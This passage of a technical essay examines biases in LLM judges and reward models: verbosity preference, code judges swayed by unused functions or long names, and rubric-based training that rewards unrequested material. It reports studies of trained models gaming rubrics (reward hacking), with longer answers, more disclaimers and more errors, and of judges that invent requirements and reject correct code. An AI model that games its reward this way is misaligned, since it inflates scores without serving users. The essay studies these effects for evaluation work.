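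Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' behaviour to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove a preference for length. Park and colleagues raised the same concern about their own training data, a set of 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer has qualities that judges tend to like. Adding these pairs raised one reward model's accuracy on their length test from 41.2% to 82.4%. But the longer answer in that test is always wrong, so a model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100%. A test for length bias needs some pairs where the longer answer is right and some where it is wrong.

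The last column of the table shows a correction to the reward model's internal calculations. Just before scoring, a model represents an answer as a list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for verbose answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents verbosity. They scaled this direction to a length of 1, called it p, and removed that part of every answer's representation:

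corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the answer lies in the verbose direction. The correction recovered more than two thirds of the lost accuracy for three of the newer models, but only about a quarter for Skywork-Llama-8B. It returned DeBERTa's accuracy to roughly chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method requires access to a model's internals, so a team that pays for a judge through an API usually can't use it.

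Some of the drop in accuracy may have been justified. The model that rewrote the answers, Llama 3.1 8B, was told to add more explanation and "additional context", which goes beyond padding. It is a fairly small model, and the steps it added may have contained mistakes. The correction doesn't rule this out, because it would also remove any other feature the verbose answers shared.

### How many pairs a test needs

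The number of pairs depends on how small a preference the team wants to detect. Suppose the judge picks the padded version in 60% of the pairs where it has a preference, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Writing p for the 60%, the number of pairs is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

1. The square root of 0.6 × 0.4 is 0.490.
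2. The top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392.
3. Dividing by 0.1 gives 13.92, and squaring that gives about 194 pairs.

Ties don't count towards the 194. If a quarter of the pairs end in a tie, the team needs about 259 pairs in total. A pair judged in both orders counts as one observation, and five padded versions of the same answer don't count as five independent pairs.

A test with 50 pairs would detect the same preference only about a quarter of the time. Fifty pairs are enough to detect a preference as strong as Llama's, which needs about 40 pairs without ties, but a preference as weak as Claude's would need about 540.

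The truncation test also needs a reasonable number of pairs, because a judge that gets 25 out of 25 right could still have a true accuracy as low as 87%.

### How a rewrite changes quality by accident

A large sample can't isolate the effect of length if the padded answers also differ from the originals in other ways. A model asked to lengthen an answer may explain a step that the original skipped, and a judge may be right to prefer that version. Padding can also make an answer worse. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a short calculation becomes chattier as well as longer, with phrases such as "ya know?" A judge may mark this version down for its tone rather than its length.

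Formatting is an even bigger risk. *Judging the Judges* gave judges the same content with and without headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale as the padding score, the preference for the formatted version ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. If a rewriting model adds bullet points to the padded answers, the test may measure a preference for bullet points.

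Truncating an answer may not make it worse. If the end is only a polite closing, the shorter version is just as good. If the cut leaves a list that stops at "First", the judge may react to the broken structure rather than the missing content. It's better to remove one needed point and repair the text around it.

A few checks catch most of these faults:

- Count the words, and discard any padded version that isn't longer than its original.
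- List the claims in the original and the padded version, and confirm that the lists match and that every claim is still correct.
- Keep the headings, lists and bold text the same.
- Have the same model reword the original at its original length. If the judge prefers the reworded version, the rewriting itself has an effect, and the padded version should be compared with the reworded one.
- Ask reviewers who don't know the purpose of the test to compare a sample of the pairs. If they also prefer the padded versions, the extra words may be useful to readers.

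## Testing a code judge with inserted material

An extra log line or input check does something when it runs, unlike padding in prose. A researcher can test how a judge treats such additions by inserting one kind into a finished patch, leaving its logic unchanged, and having the judge score it again. The regressions by Mittal and colleagues compare how much judges and developers value qualities such as error handling in existing code, but they don't measure how adding error handling to the same patch changes its score.

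### The procedure

1. Collect some patches that solve their tasks and some that don't. Wrong patches show whether added material earns undeserved credit, and correct ones show whether it costs credit.
2. Copy each patch once for each kind of material, and insert only that kind into the copy.
3. Run the same tests on the copy and the original. Compare return values, errors and any changes to files or data.
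4. Have the judge score the copies and the unchanged originals in one batch, with the same prompt and rubric.
5. Score the unchanged originals a second time, as a control for variation between runs.
6. Compare the scores for each criterion as well as the totals.
7. Ask reviewers to score a sample of the same pairs, to provide a human standard.

For the earlier request to make `load_config` return `None` when the file is missing, the insertions might be:

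| Material | Insertion | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | A line that explains the new return value | The comment is wrong, so the judge has a reason to object. |
| Logging | A line that records each file that loads | The line refers to a variable that doesn't exist yet, and the program crashes. |
| Error handling | A wrapper that catches an error, then raises it again | The wrapper hides the error, which changes what callers see. |
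| Dead code | A helper function that nothing calls | The helper has the same name as an existing function and replaces it. |

A total score can hide the effect of an insertion. Suppose a rubric gives 0.2 for clear error handling and 0.2 for changing nothing beyond the request. Adding a wrapper might earn the first 0.2 and lose the second, leaving the total unchanged even though the judge changed both scores.

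The prompt has to stay fixed because its wording can change verdicts too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed cues in the prompt but not the code. When they added a distraction, one GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing generated tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

The number of patches depends on how much the individual changes in score vary. For an 80% chance of detecting an average change at the 5% level, it is roughly:

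n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the changes / average change)²

With a standard deviation of 0.15 and an average change of 0.05, a team needs about 71 patches.

### Dead code and longer names in short programs

In *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on human solutions to beginners' programming contests. The study first appeared in May 2025, so the judges are older models. For each of five programming languages, the researchers took 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and removed all comments. The judge reasoned about each program and then called it correct or incorrect.

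One change added a function that the program never calls, and another replaced every variable name with 24 random letters. The table shows how often each judge accepted a wrong Python program.

| Judge | Original | One unused function | 24-letter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 43.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 17.2% | 18.1% |
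| GPT-4o mini | 7.3% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 3.2% | 7.2% |

The longer names made all six judges accept more wrong Python programs, although the change was small for three of them. In a follow-up with Gemini, one-letter names made the judge stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The names were meaningless, so the judge wasn't rewarding clarity. The experiment doesn't show whether long descriptive names have the same effect.

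Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models. In all five languages, GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs and Gemini accepted more. Moon and colleagues then tested Gemini on Python programs with up to eight unused functions.

| Unused functions | Average length of wrong programs | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 characters | 79.7% | 36.5% |
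| 1 | 576 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 615 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 1,020 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 1,501 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1,975 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

With eight unused functions inserted, Gemini accepted more than half of the wrong programs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.0%, because it also accepted more correct programs. A team that tracked accuracy alone would miss most of the change. Gemini had already become more lenient after one unused function, so GPT-4o might react differently to eight.

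The researchers also asked Gemini to write at least three test cases before judging. In a second step, the model worked through those tests without running the program. Adding one unused function still raised its acceptance of wrong programs by 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 under the ordinary prompt. Longer names raised it by 7.4 points instead of 11.7. Accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running the tests would be a different and probably stronger check.

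### Logging and error handling in failed patches

Faros' *The effort halo* (2026) reports a more realistic experiment, on patches to existing projects. Faros sells tools for evaluating AI-written code, and the judge it tested is part of its product. The company therefore has an interest in showing that the judge is hard to fool, so other groups need to repeat the work.

According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, one model explores the project and writes a weighted checklist for the task. The checklist covers whether the patch fixes the cause of the problem, stays within scope and fits the existing code. The judge then receives the task description, the patch and the checklist, but not the name of the model that wrote the patch. It answers yes or no to each item, and the score is the weighted share of yes answers, from 0 to 1.

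Faros made the following changes to patches that had failed their benchmark's tests.

| Change | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Neutral comments, or comments repeating the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Comments claiming that the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Removal of the original comments | −0.006 |
| Logging, error handling and comments in 149 Python patches | −0.05 |
| The same kinds of addition in TypeScript and JavaScript | −0.07 |
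| The same kinds of addition in Go | −0.03 |

For the Python test, a frontier model added about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments. Faros checked 937 insertions mechanically and found that the faulty logic was unchanged. Scores fell most on the checklist items about scope, and larger additions lowered scores more. Scores for a control group of unchanged patches hardly changed.

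The Python test combined comments, logging and error handling, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall. Comments probably contributed little, since they had almost no effect alone. Faros also inserted the material only into failed patches, and a judge might treat the same wrapper differently in a patch that works.

The fall in score does not establish scope bias either, because no human reviewers scored the altered patches. Many maintainers would object to nine new log lines in a small bug fix, and they might lower the score by more than the judge did.

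### Why the correlation and the experiment disagree

Before running the insertions, Faros had noticed that some models' failed patches scored higher than expected. Among the code features it compared, logging correlated most strongly with this over-scoring (+0.71), followed by error handling (+0.54) and comments (+0.50). From these correlations alone, a developer might expect extra logging to raise a score.

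The correlation compares models, and models that log more also differ in how they divide up a problem, name things and use existing code. Any of these could affect the judge. The insertion experiment holds them constant by comparing each patch with an altered copy of itself.

Logging is also too rare to explain much. It appeared in about 3% of the failed patches, and error handling in about 10%. If one model logged in 10% of its patches, another never logged, and each patch with logging gained 0.20, logging would create a gap of only 0.02 between the models' averages. The averages in Faros' main comparison differed by up to 0.19.

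If the correlation of 0.71 was calculated from the seven models in that comparison, it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95.

The experiment shows that adding a lot of logging doesn't raise a patch's score, but one well-placed line still might. Nine log lines added afterwards to a patch that had none are easier to recognise as clutter than a line a model writes while solving the problem, which may be where the project's developers would want one.

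Faros concludes that the judge responds to the overall structure of a model's code, which Faros calls "organic coding style." It reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations and acknowledges that it hasn't isolated the mechanism.

### Why added code helped in one study and hurt in the other

Moon and colleagues asked their judges only whether a program was correct. An unused function can't make a correct program incorrect, so under these instructions the judges had no reason to mark a program down for containing one. The function could still make the program look more thorough.

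Faros' checklist includes items about scope, and unrequested logging can change the answer to one of them from yes to no. If those items carry 10% of the weight, and the answers to all of them change from yes to no for half of the patches, the average score falls by 0.05 when no other answer changes. With a checklist about correctness alone, the same judge might give the same average score or a higher one.

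This explanation fits the results, particularly the larger fall on scope items, but neither study tested it. The studies also used different judges, and one used short contest programs while the other used patches to large projects. These differences may matter, because comments claiming that the code was correct affected the results in only one study. When Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code", Llama 3.1 70B accepted 41.9% of wrong Python programs instead of 16.5%. Similar claims did not change Faros' scores. A scope item can't explain that, but narrow yes-or-no questions or a better judge might.

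A team can test the explanation on its own judge by scoring the same altered patches twice, once with the rubric's scope items and once without. If the drop in scores disappears without the items, they caused it.

### Scores for patches that pass no tests

Faros found the over-scoring with an audit that needs no insertions. It took patches that had failed their tests, grouped them by the model that wrote them, and compared the judge's average score for each group. On 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the seven models' averages ranged from 0.68 to 0.87.

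Some of that range is justified, because a better model's failed patches may come closer to a solution. Faros therefore looked separately at patches that passed none of the task's tests. The highest-scoring model in this group averaged 0.86, although it solved only 16% of the tasks. A model that solved 33% scored lower.

Faros repeated the audit on SWE-bench Verified with patches from 15 coding agents. Among patches that passed no tests, the averages differed by as much as 0.35. Faros could also compare different agent software for two base models. Agent software is the program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code.

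| Agent software | Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average score | Failed patches by GPT-4o, average score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Tools | 0.62 | — |
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The spread is 0.21 for both models. Faros attributes it to coding style, reasoning that the model's ability is the same throughout each column. But agent software affects how well a model uses its ability, for example by helping it find the right file. It also changes which tasks fail, so the averages may cover different tasks. Luo and colleagues found that some systems leave bug-reproduction scripts in their patches, which should lower their scores on a checklist about scope. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both systems failed, after removing leftover files.

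Four current systems had solve rates between 58% and 68%, and their average scores on patches that passed no tests differed by as much as 0.10. The scores didn't follow the solve rates, since a system that solved 60% scored highest and one that solved 66% scored lowest.

### When a failed patch may be right

The audit treats a patch that passes no tests as a complete failure, which is a doubtful assumption on SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

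OpenAI describes four kinds of flaw. Three can make a reasonable patch fail: the tests may require details that the task never specified, the description may omit a requirement that the tests enforce, or the description may suggest the wrong behaviour. The fourth is tests that cover too little, which lets wrong patches pass. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding these from the flawed tasks leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark where a failed patch may be right.

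The share among failures could be larger. A model that solves 33% of the tasks fails 67%, so if it fails every task in that quarter, those tasks make up about 37% of its failures. But not every patch for those tasks will be correct, and the 217 tasks in the audit may contain more or fewer flaws than the benchmark as a whole.

Looking only at patches that pass no tests doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse. Suppose the tests call a function named `read_settings`, but the task doesn't specify a name and the patch names it `get_settings`. Every test will fail, even if the function works correctly.

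Faros had already found signs of this in *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*. The company examined 152 patches, from about 100 tasks, that had failed their tests but scored above the average for passing patches on a checklist. LLMs classified each patch with access to the official fix and the test results. Faros also scored the official fix on the same checklist, because a low score would suggest a faulty checklist.

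| Finding | Share of the 152 patches |
|---|---|
| Substantially right, but failed on something incidental | 47% |
| Valid solution with a different design from the official fix | 23% |
| Broken imports, junk files and similar faults that the judge missed | 12% |
| Incomplete work that the judge credited | 9% |
| Requested change works, but existing behaviour breaks | 7% |
| Faulty checklist | 1% |

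On this reading, the judge or its checklist was clearly wrong in about a fifth of the cases. No human checked the classification, and it comes from the company that sells the judge, so the exact shares may be unreliable. The classification still weakens the claim that high scores on failed SWE-bench Pro patches mostly reflect style. A broken import can also make an otherwise good patch fail every test. Faros found such mechanical failures in only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified, but the rate on SWE-bench Pro may differ.

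Flawed tests would raise the scores of failed patches for every model. They would explain the differences between models only if they rejected valid work from some models more often than from others, which could happen if some models produced more designs that were unusual but sound. Repeating the audit without the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers flagged would show how much of the difference between models remains.

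The repeat on SWE-bench Verified helps somewhat, because people had screened its tasks for tests that reject valid fixes. When METR (2026) asked maintainers to check 31 patches from 27 issues, they found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate of such issues could be as high as 19%. OpenAI also found many more faults among tasks chosen because its model had trouble with them.

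Each insertion test compares a patch with an altered copy of itself, so the change in score means the same thing whether the original patch was right or wrong.

A patch can pass its tests and still be bad. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a similar judge, in which an agent explores a project before writing a checklist. The judge's scores were consistent with test results, but it also flagged problems that the tests missed.

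### Correcting for a model's style

Faros now treats small differences between models as ties. In its data, the judge could reliably separate models whose average scores differed by about 0.07, a gap that corresponded to roughly ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. For closer comparisons, Faros uses a small set of tasks with test results to estimate how much each model's style raises or lowers its score, then adjusts the average.

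Suppose the judge gives models A and B average scores of 0.82 and 0.78. On the tasks with tests, it scores A's patches 0.06 higher than their test results justify and B's 0.01 higher. Subtracting these amounts leaves A at 0.76 and B at 0.77, which is effectively a tie.

Faros reports that the correction recovered most of the ranking accuracy lost to style on held-out data. A team should still check the tests before copying the method. If the tests reject A's valid solutions for differing from the official fix, A's high scores will look like a style bonus, and the correction will remove credit that A deserved.

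The correction also depends on the judge, prompt and checklist, so Faros repeats the audit and the insertions whenever any of them changes. A stable style bonus matters most when a ranking is based on averages across many tasks, but it largely cancels out when the judge chooses between several patches by the same model for one task.

### Judges that reject correct code

A judge can also be too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models descriptions of short Python functions, along with code, and asked whether the code met the description. The tasks came from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and each had a correct and a buggy version of the code. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no.

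| Judge | HumanEval, yes or no only | HumanEval, full prompt | MBPP, yes or no only | MBPP, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

The percentages show the share of correct code each judge rejected. The full prompt produced more false rejections than the simplest one for every model on all three benchmarks. An explanation alone more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval and MBPP but lowered Mistral's on all three benchmarks.

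Jin and Chen suggest that elaborate prompts encourage a more thorough and conservative review. But the judge had to give its verdict before its explanation, so the written reasoning came too late to change the verdict. The instructions about what to explain and repair after a "no" may instead have made a fault seem likely. A prompt that asks for the reasoning first could give a different result.

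The stricter prompts caught some bugs. GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of the buggy MBPP functions under the simplest prompt and none when it also had to explain itself. Under the full prompt, its false acceptances on MBPP fell from 19 to almost none, but its false rejections rose from 184 functions to 451. In the study by Moon and colleagues, GPT-4o had accepted 36.9% of wrong Python programs, so the same model can be lenient or strict depending on the prompt and the code.

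Judges sometimes demanded things the description didn't contain. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main reason, and 589 (14.1%) cited an added requirement. Llama 3.1 8B accounted for 217 of them. The most common reason, at 48.2%, was a supposed error in the logic, often without an example that would make the code fail. Mistaken claims about boundary values made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the description 11.7%.

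The remaining 12.8% include complaints about speed, style and unlikely inputs, some of which are also extra demands. Even if all of them were, added requirements would be the main reason for at most 27% of false rejections. Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a short description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution implements only one.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran both the original code and the judge's proposed correction. If the original passed the tests and the correction either behaved the same or broke something, they changed the verdict to "correct". The average false rejection rate across the five judges fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though most judges accepted slightly more bugs. However, the check used the benchmark's own tests, so a team should expect a smaller improvement unless its tests are equally good, in which case it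 has less need for a judge.

A judge that invents requirements may also reward unrequested material. If it rejects a correct `load_config` for not validating its input, it may accept the function once validation is added. The insertion test can detect this if it includes correct patches that the judge has rejected. The researcher adds whatever the judge's output listed as missing to one copy of the patch and checks whether the verdict changes. As a control, they give another copy an addition of similar size that wasn't listed.

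## How rubrics come to pay for unrequested material

A judge can follow its rubric exactly and still reward unrequested material, because of the way most rubrics turn criteria into a score. The usual method adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets:

score = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a parent asks whether a baby's fever needs a doctor tonight. The rubric gives 8 points for the right decision and 4 points for each of six other items, such as fluids, clothing and how to take a temperature, for a total of 32. An answer that gives only the right decision scores 8/32, or 0.25, while one that omits the decision but covers the other six items scores 24/32, or 0.75.

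A model in training usually can't see the rubric, so it has to guess what will earn points. Write p for the chance that an extra sentence meets a criterion of weight w, and q for the chance that it triggers a penalty of weight v. Adding the sentence raises the expected score whenever:

p × w > q × v

If no criterion penalises the sentence, the right side is zero, and even an unlikely guess is worth including.

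More penalties would change this, but they are hard to write in advance. A doctor can list the facts that a good answer about fever should contain, but not every way an answer could ramble, mislead or bury its main point. For example, nobody would think to write the criterion "does not discuss teething toys".

### Training on mostly presence-based criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

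An LLM grouped 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts by what the judge has to check for each one. The table shows how fully the model's answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training judges.

| Kind of criterion | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
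| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves out something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

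(The published absence-based totals don't quite match the averages of their two categories, but both show a small fall.)

After weighting by share, the gains on presence-based criteria raised the overall score by about 13.4 points, while the loss on absence-based criteria lowered it by only about 0.2. Disclaimers rose most, perhaps because a model can end almost any medical answer with the same advice to see a doctor.

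Answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Some growth is expected, since meeting more criteria usually takes more text. The answers also contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each question through training and found that meeting more presence-based criteria correlated with more incorrect claims (+0.20) but not with a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims.

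Mahmoud and colleagues call this part of their analysis correlational. They didn't train the same model on rubrics with more weight on absence-based criteria, which would test whether the imbalance causes the growth. They also ran each training configuration only once.

Loose grading can add to the problem. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes included giving full credit for meeting part of a criterion, or for mentioning a topic in general terms when the criterion required a specific claim. Medical answers grew 4.1-fold under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8-fold under GPT-OSS-120B.

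Even with better grading, it was unclear whether the answers had improved, because the panel's preference reversed without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

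The prompt without a rubric still set a standard. Judges had to rate conciseness and were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The reversal shows that the two standards conflict, but not which is closer to what patients or doctors want.

### Adding material to finished answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four fields and recording how a summed rubric score changes. One edit names an item from the rubric without discussing it. Another adds correct, relevant material that no criterion requires. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the paper multiplies changes by 100, so +10 means a tenth of the full score.

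| Field | Name an item | Add unrequested substance | Change in answers free of redundant material after adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −25.0 points |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | −37.5 points |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −33.6 points |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −31.9 points |

The last column comes from a separate judge, which checked whether each answer contained only helpful material and avoided repetition. The same additions that raised the rubric score made answers much more likely to fail this check.

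Naming an item raised scores most in medicine, where it raised them about a third as much as adding substance did. A mention is enough to meet many medical criteria. Science criteria are more likely to require work, such as deriving the energy needed for a particle reaction, and 195 of the 300 naming edits in science left the score unchanged. Requiring a derivation therefore stops a model from gaining by merely naming an item, but the model can still gain by elaborating.

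It's odd that the added substance received any credit, since no criterion required it. Some additions may have met a criterion by accident or made a half-met one look complete. The judge may also have scored answers more leniently when they seemed thorough. The reported figures don't separate these two explanations, though the first calls for better criteria and the second for a stricter judge.

Putting the additions inside the answer instead of at the end made little difference to the score. In 35 medical cases where the two versions added similar amounts, the score rose by 40.3 when the material was inside the answer and by 41.4 when it was at the end. These additions were larger than those in the table.

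Other edits made the medical answers worse without clearly lowering their rubric scores. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test raised the score by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the score by 1.1, so neither harmful edit had an effect larger than ordinary noise.

### Grouping criteria so that extras can't compensate

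The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on summed medical rubrics. They measured coverage with HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written for each conversation. They measured appropriateness with a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One criterion, for example, is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

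Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. According to one of them, a wordy emergency referral could distract the user from seeking care.

The paper's remedy, protocol-level rubrics, sorts a long checklist into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or recommending tests. An LLM rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail. The judge then gives all of the group's points or none:

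group credit = 1 if the answer meets every criterion and avoids the failure clause, otherwise 0

score = sum of (group weight × group credit) / total weight

In the fever example, suppose the decision and two other items form one group worth 16 points, and the remaining four items form another. The answer that leaves out the decision scores 0.5 instead of 0.75. But the short answer with only the decision falls from 0.25 to 0, because it lacks the other two items in its group. An answer that covers everything scores 1 under both methods. Grouping makes it harder for other items to make up for a missing decision, but it doesn't reward brevity, and it can lower a short answer's score if a group contains items the user didn't need.

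The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B in medicine. The figures for trained models average three training runs.

| Training score | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Criteria summed, maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
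| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Criteria summed, plus a scope criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Protocol-level rubrics, plus a scope criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under summed scoring. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9, so most of the improvement came from the change in scoring. Giving one overall score did as well as the protocol-level rubrics in medicine but helped much less in science. None of these successful methods awards points for each criterion separately. Tripling the weight of the most important criteria while still summing the scores left appropriateness at 25.3.

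Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, which is good evidence that trimming alone isn't enough to improve it. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't show that length is harmless.

The protocol-level rubrics didn't bring answers back to their original length either. Credit still adds up across groups, and the failure clauses often require more content. In the paper's example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric's 32 criteria, worth 233 points, become four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20. The first group fails if the answer omits advice not to eat or drink, and the last fails if the answer ends without a safety summary. Others fail because of something the answer says, such as a definite diagnosis, but none of the clauses mentions unrequested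 material.

Failure clauses can still discourage a specific addition. In the editing test, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the protocol-level score by 5.8 points. The clauses' effect on training is less certain. Removing most of them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, but scores vary at least that much between training runs.

Adding a scope criterion had a clearer effect. To meet it, a response had to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under summed scoring and 6.3 under protocol-level rubrics, without lowering coverage. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The judge also applied it unreliably. A stronger model reviewed a sample of answers that had failed the criterion only after gaining extra detail,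 and rated 67.3% of the failures unwarranted.

According to *Eat Your Precision* (2026), after training with an earlier checklist method produced wordy introductions, its developers added general criteria against excessive and off-topic content. The paper instead proposes rewarding precision, which counts a piece of content only if it is both necessary and correct.

With penalties alone, models learn to leave out too much. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a training score that penalised unsupported content but not missing content raised the measure of factual support from 0.214 to 0.412. But coverage of the rubric fell from 0.459 to 0.334, because the model could avoid the penalty by leaving content out.

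Stricter grouping also works better for some tasks than others. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of research topics, models trained on protocol-level rubrics scored slightly lower than those trained on summed rubrics (61.1 versus 62.9 for Qwen3-4B). The protocol-trained models sometimes left out less common cases that a researcher would have wanted.

### A rubric that made answers shorter

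Training on rubric scores can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' rubrics into 29 reusable criteria. An LLM picked the relevant ones for each prompt, about 11.5 on average. An answer earned +1 for each desirable criterion it met and −1 for each undesirable one, and the reward was the average, so the scoring was still additive.

| Training score | Average final answer |
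|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 tokens |
| Five fixed qualities, such as accuracy and completeness | 601 tokens |
| Physicians' own rubrics for each prompt | 425 tokens |
| Health-SCORE | 364 tokens |

Under one of the 29 criteria, a response should not be long, redundant or full of unnecessary information. When the LLM selects this criterion, it carries about 9% of the weight. That is roughly the combined weight of all the absence-based criteria in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. Another criterion forbids clinical details that the user didn't report. Both criteria directly favor leaving material out.

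These penalties can't easily explain most of the change, though. The physicians' rubrics produced 258 of the 319 tokens of shortening, so something that both training runs shared may matter more. The physicians' rubrics could contain similar penalties, or the cause could be the tasks, which involve health data and often need only a faithful summary. In one example, a user asks for a short account of a child's ear infection as a clinical note. The original model adds examination findings and treatments, while the trained model mostly rearranges the facts it received.

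The model also had the rubric in its prompt during training, so it could read the instruction to be brief and had less reason to guess what might earn points. The comparison changes several features at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Training with and without the conciseness criterion, on the same tasks and with the same prompt, would be a better test.

Yang and colleagues warn that a model can still exploit a rubric with shorter answers, for example by using stock phrases or too many disclaimers. A drop in length therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped exploiting the rubric.

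### Who judged the trained models' answers

In all three training studies, only LLMs judged the trained models' answers. People helped write the standards or check the judges.

| Study | Judges of the trained models' answers | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Three LLMs, with and without rubrics | Medical and science experts graded other models' answers to check the judges. |
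| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | LLMs, with and without rubrics | Physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria and graded other answers. |
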